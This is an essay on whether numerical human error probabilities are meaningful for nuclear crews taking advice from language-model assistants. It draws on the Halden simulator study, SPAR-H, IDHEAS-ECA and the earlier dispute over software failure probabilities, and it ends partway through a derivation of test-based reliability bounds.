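# Whether numerical human error probabilities are meaningful for open-ended language-model advice

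## What a human error probability is and why chat-style advice calls it into question

A human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers use HEPs mostly in risk models of nuclear power plants and other hazardous installations, where a serious accident often requires both human error and equipment failure. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the work of identifying how people can fail at safety tasks and, often, estimating how likely they are to fail. It developed around tasks with a written procedure and a known right answer, such as opening a particular valve or starting a particular pump in time.

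Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit that pattern badly. An operator can ask one anything, in any words, over any number of turns, and the reply is free text. It is an open question whether an HEP for a crew that takes such advice describes anything about the crew or is only somebody's guess.

### How a risk model uses the number

Risk models of this sort come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), usually called probabilistic safety assessment outside the United States. The analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines the main terms in its glossary. An accident sequence begins with an initiating event that disrupts normal operation, such as the loss of power from the grid. It continues with basic events, the individual failures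 that the analyst does not break down further, such as a generator that does not start, a valve that sticks, or an operator who does not act. A minimal cutset is a combination of failures just sufficient to damage the reactor core. In the NRC's example, losing the grid and every emergency diesel generator is one such set. The electric cooling pumps need not break down as well, because they have no power.

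To get the frequency of a cutset, the analyst multiplies. Take an invented plant that loses its normal cooling once in ten years (λ = 0.1 per year). Its backup pumps then fail on one occasion in a thousand (q = 0.001), and when they do, the crew fails to bring in an alternative source of cooling on one occasion in twenty (h = 0.05). The frequency of core damage by this route is

f = λ × q × h = 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per year,

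or once in 200,000 years. The HEP is h. Adding up the cutsets gives, to a good approximation, the core damage frequency of the whole plant.

An analyst who distrusts h and leaves it out still assumes a value for it. Multiplying λ by q alone gives 0.0001 per year, which is right only for a crew that always fails, so the analyst has implicitly set h to 1. If the analyst instead assumes that the crew will cope and drops the sequence from the model, h is implicitly 0. In both cases, nobody has stated or defended the value. This is the best practical reason for having an explicit number, and it applies equally to open-ended advice, because once crews consult a chatbot during an accident, its influence on them affects f whether or not anyone can estimate the effect.

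Analysts also set the human term to 0 and to 1 to measure its importance. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that disappears when an event's probability is set to 0, and risk achievement worth is the increase in risk when the analyst assumes the failure has happened. In the invented plant, the risk with the term at 1 is 0.0001 per year higher than with it at 0, whatever the value of h. An analyst can therefore tell that a crew action matters a good deal before anyone has agreed on how often crews fail at it.

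### What counts as a failure, and under what conditions

A PRA represents human error as human failure events. Each is a failure of a required human action, or a harmful action, that makes a component, system or function unavailable. The HEP is the probability of such an event. Analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which the crew does not do what the system requires, from errors of commission, in which the crew does something wrong or uncalled for. In its 2005 guide to good practice in HRA, the NRC asks analysts to define each event for a particular plant and accident sequence, and to cover both diagnosing what the situation needs and doing it.

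The stated conditions are treated as performance shaping factors, which raise or lower the probability. The NRC's list for control rooms includes procedures, training, task complexity, workload, team dynamics and the timing of the scenario. The analyst uses one of many published methods to calculate the probability from the task and its conditions.

A further complication is dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. In *Human Reliability Analysis*, a critical review for managers, French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) describe seven safety barriers in a row, each of which fails one time in ten. The whole system fails one time in ten million only if the barriers are independent, and human behaviour tends to link them, since a tired or hurried crew can weaken several at once. The NRC deals with this partly through a rule of thumb that the combined probability of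 several human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below roughly 0.0001 to 0.00001. An assistant in the control room raises the same concern, because two operators who check each other's diagnosis are a weaker safeguard if both have read the same reply.

### An operator asks a language model what is wrong

Suppose the alarms in the invented plant could indicate either a loss of cooling or a faulty instrument. A control-room operator describes the panel to a language-model assistant and asks what is wrong. The assistant gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, the operator asks it two more questions, and the crew acts.

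The case is hypothetical but plausible. Andreas Bye of the Halden research project in Norway reports that many people now talk about using language models to help operators diagnose the state of a plant. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) mostly responds with questions about whether the model would always have to be right, and whether operators would trust it even when it fails and distrust it when it is right.

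Some assistants built on language models are not open-ended in this way. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool, in which physics-based models identify the fault, a separate reasoning program restricts what the language model can output, and the language model puts the finding into plain words. An analyst could list the faults such a tool can report and treat it much like any other instrument. The operator in the example has no such list. The operator's question may leave out the one pressure reading that matters, a second operator would word it differently, and the follow-up questions can lead the crew away from a mistake or further into it.

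An unsigned page on a nuclear-engineering website, also titled *Human Reliability Analysis*, lists three candidates for new human failure events in this setting: following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice, and accepting invented information as fact. These are a sensible start, but if the operator leaves out the pressure reading and receives a reasonable answer to an incomplete question, it is not obvious that the advice was incorrect or at what point the failure occurred.

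The assistant's accuracy and the HEP are different quantities, though easily confused. Bye contrasts the 94% of correct answers that AI engineers may be content with and the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. The contrast is fair if the plant's safety depends on the assistant alone, but in a PRA it rarely would, because the crew's failure is one factor among several. If the assistant were wrong 6% of the time, and crews acted on half of the wrong answers and made no other mistakes, h would be 0.03, slightly lower than the 0.05 in the invented plant. That half is a conditional error rate, the share of occasions on which people err when the advice is wrong, and testing the assistant alone cannot measure it.

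### Frequency or degree of belief

The figure 0.05 can mean two different things. It can be a frequency, meaning that crews fail on one in twenty of the occasions when they face this task in these conditions. The NRC's glossary defines probability this way, as the ratio of actual occurrences to possible ones. The set of occasions counted is the reference class, and without it the ratio can't be calculated. The figure can also be a degree of belief, an informed person's confidence that the crew will fail, which can apply to an event that happens only once. The NRC also allows for this reading. Its glossary treats probability distributions as expressions of the state of knowledge about a parameter, and its definition of HRA includes expert judgment as a source of estimates alongside data and models.

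A sceptic who reads a human error probability as a frequency will ask what the reference class is when an operator consults an assistant. Counting all consultations in all control rooms would combine requests for a pump's rated flow with diagnoses of a developing accident, and the resulting error rate would describe neither well. If the class is limited to one alarm pattern, wording, set of follow-up questions and software version, it has only one member. Any class in between depends on a decision about which differences matter. Analysts of ordinary crew errors face the same difficulty, since no two accidents are alike, but procedures take different crews through the same steps. Free conversation removes much of that consistency. On the frequency reading, then, the number may not refer to anything.

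The sceptic needs a different objection to the second reading, because an expert can always state a belief. If she puts the probability that the crew will go wrong at 0.1, everyone will understand her. The sceptic can object instead that nothing supports the belief. If one expert offers 0.01 and another 0.3, and neither has ever watched a crew use an assistant, the thirtyfold gap reflects differences between the experts and is little evidence about crews.

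The reference-class problem may remain even if the analyst treats an HEP as a belief. The NRC's good-practice guide splits the uncertainty in an HEP into two parts. The aleatory part is random variation, such as which crew happens to be on shift. The epistemic part is ignorance of "the true expected performance of the human for a given context". On that account, the analyst's distribution is a belief about a rate of performance, and that rate is defined only for a given context. An analyst can still hold a belief about how tonight's crew will respond to tonight's alarms, but a PRA covers years of operation and needs a value that represents many such nights.

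### Three requirements for a meaningful number

An HEP can carry information about crews who use an assistant if people can recognise the failure when it occurs, somebody has specified the occasions to which the number applies, and evidence obtainable at least in principle could change the estimate.

Deciding what counts as a human failure is difficult even when no chatbot is involved. In *The Human Failure event*, Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) argue that HRA has never rigorously defined its basic unit, the human failure event. Some analysts apply the term to a single failed task and others to the failure of a whole objective, so a crew that misreads one gauge but still reaches the right diagnosis has produced a human failure event under the first usage but not the second. Paglioni and colleagues propose reserving the term for failed objectives. French and colleagues raise a deeper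 doubt with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a hydrogen bubble formed that neither the designers nor the operators had anticipated. They decline to call the operators' actions an error, since those actions were sensible given what the operators believed was happening.

The proposal by Paglioni and colleagues helps considerably with the running example. Two observers could disagree about whether the operator relied on the assistant too much, but they could use the plant's instruments to check whether the crew established alternative cooling before the core was uncovered. If the failure is defined as not establishing cooling in time, it is no vaguer than it was before the assistant arrived, and the conversation becomes one of the conditions under which the crew works, like training and procedures. This definition also covers a crew that acted sensibly on bad advice, since a PRA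 does not need to assign blame.

An analyst can specify the class of occasions without fixing the wording of the conversation, just as an analyst doesn't have to fix which crew is on shift. The NRC's guide allows differences between crews to be treated as random variation and averaged. An analyst could similarly specify licensed crews at one type of plant, a family of scenarios with ambiguous alarms and a particular version of the assistant, and let the operators type what they like. The questions would then vary within the class, as they would in service. This seems to be the best answer to the claim that open-endedness by itself makes the number meaningless. Its weak point is change over time. If the supplier replaces the software every few months, and operators change their habits as they get used to it, the specified conditions may end before there have been enough occasions to estimate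 an error rate.

There is almost no evidence at present. According to the web page on HRA, no empirical data exist on human error rates with language-model advisers in nuclear work, and all current values are illustrative. A companion page, *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, reports the same as of April 2026. But the third requirement concerns evidence that could exist. An estimate of 0.05 meets it if the person who made it would move to 0.3 after seeing six out of twenty crews fail in a simulator, but not if that person could dismiss every unwelcome result by saying that the software has since been updated.

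A number can meet these requirements and still be too imprecise for a decision. HEPs are imprecise even under favorable conditions. For errors made before an accident begins, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position after maintenance, the NRC describes a factor of 10 to 100 between the lower and upper bounds as typical. If h in the invented plant lies anywhere from 0.005 to 0.5, the frequency of core damage lies between 0.0000005 and 0.00005 per year. If the regulator wants this sequence below 0.0001 per year, the estimate is precise enough despite its width. If the limit is 0.00001, the range is too wide to show whether the sequence meets it, although the estimate means the same thing in both cases.

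### Sceptics, bounds and qualitative analysis

French and colleagues are among the clearest sceptics about HEPs in general. They sort situations into known, knowable, complex and chaotic, according to how well people understand cause and effect. They think quantitative HRA suits the first two. Where human behaviour can enter the other two, they hold that nobody can currently produce valid failure probabilities for the system as a whole, and they advise managers to take such figures with a "pinch of salt". They expect better quantitative methods in time, so they do not claim that the numbers are meaningless in principle. Their 2011 paper does not discuss language models. No comparable author extends this scepticism to chat-style advice, and the case for doing so is mostly assembled from scattered statements, such as Bye's remark that one cannot in principle trust language models 100% or the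 web page's caveat that its values are illustrative. Neither writer concludes that an HEP for such advice would be meaningless. The argument would be that an operator with ambiguous alarms may already be in a situation where French and colleagues distrust the numbers, and that free conversation adds variation that nobody has sampled. The argument has to rest on the second point, because the first counts equally against HEPs for crews with no assistant.

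Those who favour bounds reply that the risk model needs a value, and that a pessimistic one is better than an unstated one. A bounded estimate is a range or a pessimistic limit used in place of a single best value, and nuclear analysts have long worked with such limits. The NRC distinguishes a conservative analysis, where the HEP is set at a value the true probability is unlikely to exceed, from a bounding analysis, where it is set at 1. Its guide allows no individual value below 0.1 in a first pass over crew actions after an accident has begun. The NRC also warns that inflated values can direct attention to the wrong actions. Bye supports part of the argument as it applies to AI, writing that the industry will still have to rely on PRA to establish how safe a plant is and that HRA methods that start from the human remain usable. He does not argue for bounds or discuss open-ended dialogue.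 However, a limit below 1, such as 0.3, is a claim that crews will seldom do worse, so it has to meet the same three requirements as any other estimate. Even a value of 1 bounds only the failures that the analyst has entered in the risk model. If the assistant talks a crew into switching off pumps that were working, and the risk model has no such event, a pessimistic h for some other action does not cover it.

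The qualitative alternative is to study how and why a crew could go wrong with the assistant, and what would prevent it, without assigning probabilities. French and colleagues come close to this. They recommend what they call formative uses of HRA, in which an organisation learns from the analysis and improves its design and management, over summative uses, which aim at an overall failure probability. Formative work still includes a rough ranking of the possible errors. Erik Hollnagel's objection to error probabilities also supports a more qualitative approach. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) argues that the question to ask is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, and treats this as a problem of design and governance, with remedies that include structured independent verification and periodic exercises in manual review. Stein is writing about people who review safety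 documents, who have months where an operator has minutes, and he is not arguing against HEPs. In the control room, a qualitative analysis might find that the crew's only source of information about the cooling system is one the assistant also uses, and the plant could install a second instrument without anyone having estimated h. The regulator may still want a core damage frequency for the plant with the assistant in use, and for that somebody has to choose a value for h.

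## Steam generator tube rupture: calculated error probabilities tested against simulator crews

Analysts routinely choose values for h, and the job is fairly easy for some accidents, such as the rupture of a steam generator tube. In a pressurised water reactor, hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes inside each steam generator, and separate water around the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam side, and some of the radioactivity can escape through the relief valves there. The crew must identify the damaged generator and isolate it, for instance by closing the valve on its main steam line. They then cool the reactor system, lower its pressure until the leak stops, and shut off the emergency injection pumps when it is safe.

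The well-known signs of a tube rupture are radiation alarms on the steam side and a rising water level in one generator. A written emergency procedure, called E-3 at plants that follow the Westinghouse guidelines, covers the whole response. An observer with a stopwatch can see whether the right valves closed in time. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, uses a tube rupture to show what information an analyst should have before calculating anything: where the action begins and ends, what counts as success, who acts, on which cue, under which procedure and within what time. Hildebrandt is writing about language models that help the analyst, not the operator, but the list applies to any human reliability analysis. If the relevant part of the procedure is missing, the analysis should stop until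 somebody supplies it.

Even for a tube rupture, researchers have to choose what counts as success, because a crew that isolates the generator late does not necessarily damage the core. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the main source for what follows, set time limits, such as 25 minutes from the rupture, based partly on what trainers expect of a good crew. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would more commonly define failure as the generator overfilling and its relief valve opening. The NRC acknowledges that limits based on training expectations can make the definition of failure somewhat artificial.

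### From the task to a number

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the widely used methods. The NRC published it as a handbook in 1983. The analyst splits the action into elements, such as reading a gauge or picking a switch from a panel, and looks up an error probability for each in the handbook's tables. The analyst then adjusts these values for conditions such as stress and combines them, using formulas for dependence between one error and the next. The analyst estimates the probability of a diagnosis error separately, and this probability falls as the crew has more time.

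SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is quicker. The analyst does not go through the elements of the task but starts any diagnosis at a nominal 0.01, then multiplies by a number for each of eight performance shaping factors. Suppose the radiation monitors are dead and a second fault confuses the picture. An analyst might rate the situation as highly complex (a multiplier of 5), the stress as high (2) and the procedures as poor for this case (5). The multipliers come to 50 and the raw product to 0.5. One more multiplier of 5 would push it to 2.5, which is impossible for a probability, so SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors:

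HEP = (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 49 + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34.

The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or 0.34.

The ratings are harder to check than the arithmetic, and two defensible changes to them would lower the HEP by a factor of eight. An analyst who found the situation only moderately complex would enter 2 in place of the first 5 and get about 0.17. If the same analyst also thought the procedures adequate, only two unfavourable factors would remain, so the correction would no longer apply and the HEP would be 0.04.

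The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022) describes the agency's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, which NRC staff wrote because people had begun to apply HRA to situations that the older methods did not cover. The analyst estimates two probabilities, Pt and Pc. Pt is the chance that the crew needs more time than it has. Because the time required and the time available are both uncertain, the analyst gives each a distribution and calculates how often the first would exceed the second. Pc is the chance that the crew goes wrong even with enough time. For each critical task, the analyst asks whether the crew could fail at detecting the signs, understanding them, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. The base probabilities of these failures depend on how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is and how complex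 the task is. The analyst then adjusts them with weights for other conditions, such as staffing, training and distraction, and adds up the results for the possible failures to get Pc.

The crew fails if either thing happens. Treating the two as independent gives

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

With invented values of 0.10 for Pc and 0.05 for Pt, the result is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, slightly less than their sum of 0.15.

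### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study, which ran from 2007 to 2011, was the first major attempt to compare predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) with what licensed crews did in the kinds of accidents that a probabilistic risk assessment contains. It used the Halden project's full-scope simulator. The fourteen crews came from one plant with two reactors, and thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions. The crews did not know which accidents they would face. The staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions reviewed the analysts' submissions before looking at the crew results.

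Each crew faced two versions of a tube rupture. The base version was a textbook case. In the complex version, a steam line also broke, and the radiation indications that would normally reveal the rupture were missing. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reported the tube-rupture phase, which covered nine human failure events. The table lists them from hardest to easiest. The order also reflects near misses and what the researchers saw on the recordings.

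| What the crew had to do | Version | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close off a leaking relief valve whose indicator showed "closed" | Complex | 7 of 7 | Very difficult |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Complex | 7 of 14 | Difficult |
| Lower the pressure in the reactor system | Complex | 2 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Lower the pressure in the reactor system | Base | 1 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
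| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Base | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor system | Base | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor system | Complex | 0 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Close off a leaking relief valve whose indicator showed "open" | Complex | 0 of 7 | Easy |
| Stop the emergency injection | Base | 0 of 14 | Very easy |

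Every crew in both versions eventually found and isolated the right generator. The only failure in the base case was a crew that exceeded the time limit, and four others came within two minutes of doing so. Half the crews exceeded the limit in the complex case.

The two relief-valve rows show the most striking result. The valve leaked equally in both groups, and every crew had five minutes to close the block valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve open closed the block valve in time, but all seven whose indicator showed "closed" failed, because the procedure took them on to the next step and clearer signs of a leak appeared only later. A single HEP for "closing off a leaking relief valve" would have described neither group, because the error rates are conditional on whether the crew's information was right. Crews told by an assistant that a valve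 is shut could be in much the same position as the second group, though people may well trust an indicator lamp and a chatbot to different degrees.

In the complex isolation task, the usual conditions for moving to E-3 did not appear, so most crews got there by reasoning from what they could see, mainly the rising level in one generator. Although they were partly improvising, the researchers could still count how many crews were late. More generally, the NRC found that crews using the emergency procedures did not all follow the same path. They moved at different speeds, looped back at different points and sometimes chose different procedures, and in the harder scenarios they largely had to rely on their own judgment. Analysts have therefore, knowingly or not, been putting numbers on partly improvised work for decades, and the contrast between following procedures and free conversation is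 less sharp than a sceptic about chat-style advice might want.

A count of failures doesn't show how the other crews succeeded, which mattered in a second accident in the study. The steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to switch to an emergency way of cooling the reactor before the generators boiled dry. The procedure told crews to switch when the level in two generators fell below 12%, but in the complex version two of the three level readings were wrong and never fell that low. Simulator problems left ten usable runs, in which seven crews failed. Two of the other three succeeded because high reactor pressure met another criterion for switching. One had raised the pressure by starting the injection pumps early, and the other by failing to reduce the pressure in the steam generators. The third crew spotted the bad readings but then waited so long that the expert observer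 gave it 1 out of 5. All three count as successes in a PRA, but it would be rash to expect the two accidental ones to happen again at a plant with slightly different equipment.

### How close the analysts came

The teams' estimates for a single tube-rupture event differed by a factor of up to about a hundred, even with the highest and lowest removed, and even though all the teams had the same detailed description of the scenario and the same strict definition of failure. For the loss of water supply, the spread was nearer a factor of ten, perhaps because the analysts had by then seen and discussed the tube-rupture results.

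Many teams set their HEPs too low for the two hardest tube-rupture events. The NRC found that in some analyses the team had left out diagnosis, and in others it had described the difficulty but not accounted for it in the number. A Mexican team using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, assumed that crews who had entered the emergency procedures would diagnose the rupture correctly. The team made better predictions for the other accident with the same method, so the error seems to have come at least as much from the analysts' assumptions as from the method.

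Taken together, the predicted HEPs fell as the tasks got easier, at least across the four hardest tube-rupture events. The analysts did not clearly distinguish among the five easier events, and the crews' results did not separate them well either. Individual analyst teams did worse than the aggregate. Many ranked the events in the wrong order, and some gave very hard and very easy tasks HEPs that differed by less than a factor of ten.

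No method was best, and none gave consistently high or low error probabilities. An analyst therefore can't rely on a method's reputation for caution to get a safe upper limit. The NRC names SPAR-H and ASEP as examples of methods that may be unsuitable for this purpose.

The qualitative predictions were more accurate. Some teams first described the ways a crew could fail and the circumstances that would make each one likely, as analysts do when using the French utility EDF's MERMOS method or the NRC's ATHEANA. These scenarios often matched what crews later did. The teams' HEPs were not necessarily closer to the data, because converting the scenarios into probabilities still depended on expert judgment. This somewhat supports the view that HRA is most useful as a study of how people fail.

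The analysts also misjudged dependence between failures. Most teams had assumed that a crew which fails once is likely to fail again, and had predicted a harder task than the crews found. The seven crews that missed the first deadline in the loss-of-water accident all started emergency cooling within the further 25 minutes available, one with a minute to spare. The analysts had looked at what stayed the same, mainly the crew and the procedure, but by then the false level readings had flattened into straight lines, which made the broken instruments easier to recognise.

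Nearly every method in the Halden study had only one team, which made it hard to tell a poor method from a poor application of it. In a follow-up at an American plant, the NRC had several teams use the same method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes this follow-up as an effort to confirm and expand on the earlier insights. If two teams with the same method and facts give different HEPs, part of the difference comes from the analysts rather than the crew. The NRC also began work on the IDHEAS family of methods, partly to reduce this variability.

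### What fourteen crews cannot measure

The Halden data provide almost no test of HEPs of 0.001 or less, which are common in a plant's risk model. When none of fourteen crews fails, the NRC puts the HEP between 0.0001 and 0.13 with 90% confidence, so predictions of 0.0002 and 0.1 would both be consistent with the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.001, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, because at a rate of 0.001 the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs is about 5%. Large HEPs are much easier to test, since seven failures in ten runs determine the value to within about a factor of two.

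The organisers knew this before they started, so they gave more weight to whether analysts identified the right difficulties and ranked the tasks correctly than to whether an HEP matched the count of crew failures. The study is decent evidence that HRA can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, at least across many analysts, and that it tends to underestimate the chance of error in the worst cases. It is very weak evidence that any particular small HEP is accurate.

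The simulator runs also differed from real operation. The crews had three people each, fewer than at their own plant, and worked from computer screens instead of panels and alarm tiles, and nobody was in danger. The NRC regards such differences as one reason not to copy failure counts from a simulator straight into a PRA. The counts are still meaningful for their reference class, which is crews from this plant facing these faults in this simulator. How far they apply beyond it is an open question.

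### Larger collections of simulator data

Critics of HRA sometimes describe HEPs as guesswork, and for the older tables and multipliers the criticism is partly fair. The best reply is to collect more data. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has built a database called HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction) from observations of operators in full-scope digital simulators. The NRC's counterpart, SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), gathers results from the simulator training that licensed crews already do. Routine training can supply far more runs than a special experiment.

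The Korean institute also has a method for turning its data into HEPs, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*. The analyst breaks the procedure into "primitive tasks" of about twenty types, each with an error probability from the simulators of one Korean reactor design, the APR1400. The probability is 0.00011 for verifying an alarm, 0.00031 for evaluating a trend, 0.00216 for diagnosing, 0.00562 for transferring to another procedure and 0.00184 for operating a simple on-off control. A minimal tube-rupture response with one of each adds up to about 0.01. If the procedure is poor, the analyst multiplies the value for transferring to another procedure by 5, which alone would raise the total to about 0.03. The analyst then reduces the sum to allow for colleagues who notice the mistake.

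The time part has its own formula. If the crew has Ta minutes and needs Tr, the probability of running out of time is

F = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta / Tr) / σ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ, which describes how much crews vary in speed, is 0.3403 in the Korean data. Suppose a crew has 25 minutes and needs 15. Then ln(25/15) is 0.51, dividing by σ gives 1.50, and F is about 0.07. In this example the clock is a bigger threat than the mistakes.

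This improves on asking an expert for a number because an outsider can see which observations a value rests on, and new observations could change it. It therefore meets the third requirement in the previous section. Some judgment remains, since the multipliers are round numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 10, which look more like expert opinion than measurement. Kim and colleagues also assign no uncertainty to an HEP of 0.5 or more. That is hard to reconcile with the Halden results, where seven failures in fourteen runs are compatible with a probability anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Their paper evaluates how usable the method's software is, but not whether the sums predict crew failures. Settling that would take a blind comparison like the one at Halden.

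### The same rupture with a chat assistant

If an operator in the complex tube rupture could ask a chat assistant what is happening, analysts could still check whether the crew isolated the correct generator by the deadline. The time formula would also still work. If five minutes of typing and reading raise the time the crew needs from 15 minutes to 20, the probability of running out of time rises from about 0.07 to about 0.26. Analysts would need to measure how long such consultations take and how much time they save when the answer is good, which they could do in ordinary simulator studies.

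When an operator reaches the diagnosis by talking with an assistant, there is no written procedure to analyse. EMBRACE's software finds the primitive tasks by looking up each sentence of the procedure in a database. A conversation has no sentences to look up until the operator and the assistant have produced them, and the next crew will produce different ones. The nearest entry in the Korean table, 0.00184, is the probability of getting a request to somebody outside the control room wrong, and it does not cover believing a bad reply.

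With an assistant, the cues are no longer fixed either. At Halden, every crew in a given version of the scenario faced the same faults, and the researchers knew which indications were missing or false. The assistant's reply is an additional cue that depends on what the operator chose to report, and no one can list in advance all the forms it might take.

IDHEAS-ECA can account for an assistant better than a table of procedure steps can. Its categories of detecting, understanding and deciding apply however the crew reaches its view, so an analyst could treat the assistant as an information source of doubtful reliability. But the method does not provide a figure for how unreliable the assistant is, or for how often an operator who has read its plausible advice will go back and check the generator levels. Testing fourteen crews with an assistant would yield a failure count, as it did for the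 fourteen without one, but until someone runs that test the analyst has no table from which to calculate how often such crews would fail.

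## The earlier dispute over software failure probabilities in nuclear risk models

When nuclear plants began to replace analog control equipment with computers, risk analysts had no table of failure rates for the software. Relays and power supplies wear out, and engineers can count how often. Software does not wear out, but fails when particular circumstances trigger a mistake in its specification, design or code. Exactly the same circumstances will cause the same failure again. Many engineers therefore doubted that a program could have a failure probability, much as people now doubt that a human error probability means anything for a crew taking advice from a chatbot.

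### A program that always does the same thing

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to predicting software failure rates with statistical techniques meant for random hardware failures. They report that many practising engineers are suspicious of this practice but that no academic paper had challenged it. *Risk management*, a 1996 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, argues instead that PRA techniques suit physical systems, whose failure modes and dependences people understand fairly well, and that software lacks those characteristics. An engineer could accept that software failures are random and still agree with the Sandia paper that nobody knows enough to estimate their probability.

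The usual answer to the first objection is that the randomness comes from outside the program. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Tockey (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, started from the premise that software is inherently deterministic and concluded that the sensible question is how reliable it is for a given set of inputs. Another contributor argued that the main uncertainty comes from the software's interaction with the outside world, since nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will arrive. Someone replying to Tockey added that it also matters how often each possible input occurs.

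Engineers call that distribution the operational profile. If Q(x) is the chance that the next demand on the program presents input x, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 when it does not, the failure probability is

p = Σ Q(x) × F(x),

summed over all inputs. Every F(x) is fixed, as the objectors say, but p can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Take an invented shutdown program that goes wrong only when pressure falls unusually fast. If one demand in a thousand involves such a fall at one plant, and one in twenty at another, identical code has a failure probability of 0.001 at the first plant and 0.05 at the second.

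A software failure probability therefore describes a program in a particular setting, just as an HEP describes a crew under stated conditions. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) applies this to nuclear plants. A steam generator tube rupture and a loss-of-coolant accident produce different patterns of pressure, temperature and water level, which exercise different parts of the reactor protection system's logic. The same system may therefore need a different failure probability for each accident.

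This seems to answer the objection from determinism well, but it does not help an analyst who cannot find out Q. For a chat assistant, finding out Q is the harder problem.

### The Brookhaven workshop

The NRC's outside advisory committee on reactor safety has a subcommittee on digital systems, which recommended that the agency examine the philosophical basis of software failure. In 2008 the NRC gave the job to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which convened an international panel of experts in software reliability, PRA or both. On 23 November 2009 the NRC released Brookhaven's account of the meeting as *Transmittal of Report on Workshop on Philosophical Basis for Incorporating Software Failures*.

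According to Chu and colleagues, the panel agreed that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", but that people describe it with probabilities because they do not know enough to account for all the variables behind it. The panel also agreed that software fails, that analysts can treat its failures probabilistically, that software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful, and that reliability models of digital systems can include them.

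The panel bases the probability on incomplete knowledge, which makes it closer to a degree of belief than to a frequency. Chu and colleagues themselves assume that the conditions around the software follow a random process, which makes the probability closer to a frequency. The difference hardly matters for a reactor protection system, because the plant's PRA already describes fairly well which demands will arise and how often. Without such a description, the panel's wording still permits a probability, but only as someone's degree of belief.

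The panel's agreement is also limited as evidence, because people who work on software reliability and PRA were likely to find it meaningful to combine the two. Daniels and Tudor were also still disputing the statistics thirteen years later. But the agreement does show that specialists who fully accepted that software is deterministic saw no contradiction in giving it a failure probability.

The panel left the choice of method largely open. Brookhaven's analysts wrote in the NRC's 2011 draft *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* that the panelists had identified a few general methods. According to the NRC, members of an earlier international task group, which met in October 2008, generally agreed that risk models need to account for software failures and that data were scarce, but their opinions on modelling methods varied. In 2015, one of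 the NRC's advisers was still calling digital control systems a "thorny" issue.

Brookhaven then developed two methods. One was a Bayesian belief network, which used conditional probabilities to estimate the number of defects left in the code from the quality of the programming work, and the chance of failure from the number of defects. Experts supplied many of the probabilities. The NRC's advisory subcommittee was sceptical, partly because experts can be biased and partly because it is difficult to convert a count of defects into a failure rate. In 2018, nine years after the panel had declared such probabilities meaningful, the NRC published *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model for Quantifying the Probability of Software Failure*. The report applied the network to two real systems but called it inappropriate to use the results in regulatory decisions because the team had so little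 data.

### Ten thousand simulated demands

Brookhaven's other method was to test the software. Chu and colleagues chose the control system of an experimental cooling loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system has to trigger a reactor shutdown when conditions in the loop become abnormal. They took the 200 leading combinations of failures from the reactor's PRA and sampled them according to their frequency. They then filled in details that a PRA omits. For example, a flow-control valve that closes by mistake might take 15 to 45 seconds to close. A physical simulation turned each case into a stream of temperatures, pressures and flows, and an automated rig fed these to the control system.

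The team ran 10,000 cases and triggered no software defects. One apparent failure did not recur, and the team attributed it to the test equipment. A few shutdown signals came early or late, probably because the modules that convert analog signals were slightly inaccurate.

A clean record of this kind gives an upper limit on the failure probability, by the same reasoning that called for 3,000 clean simulator runs to show a crew error rate below 0.001. If the true value is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which for large n is about

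p ≈ 3 / n.

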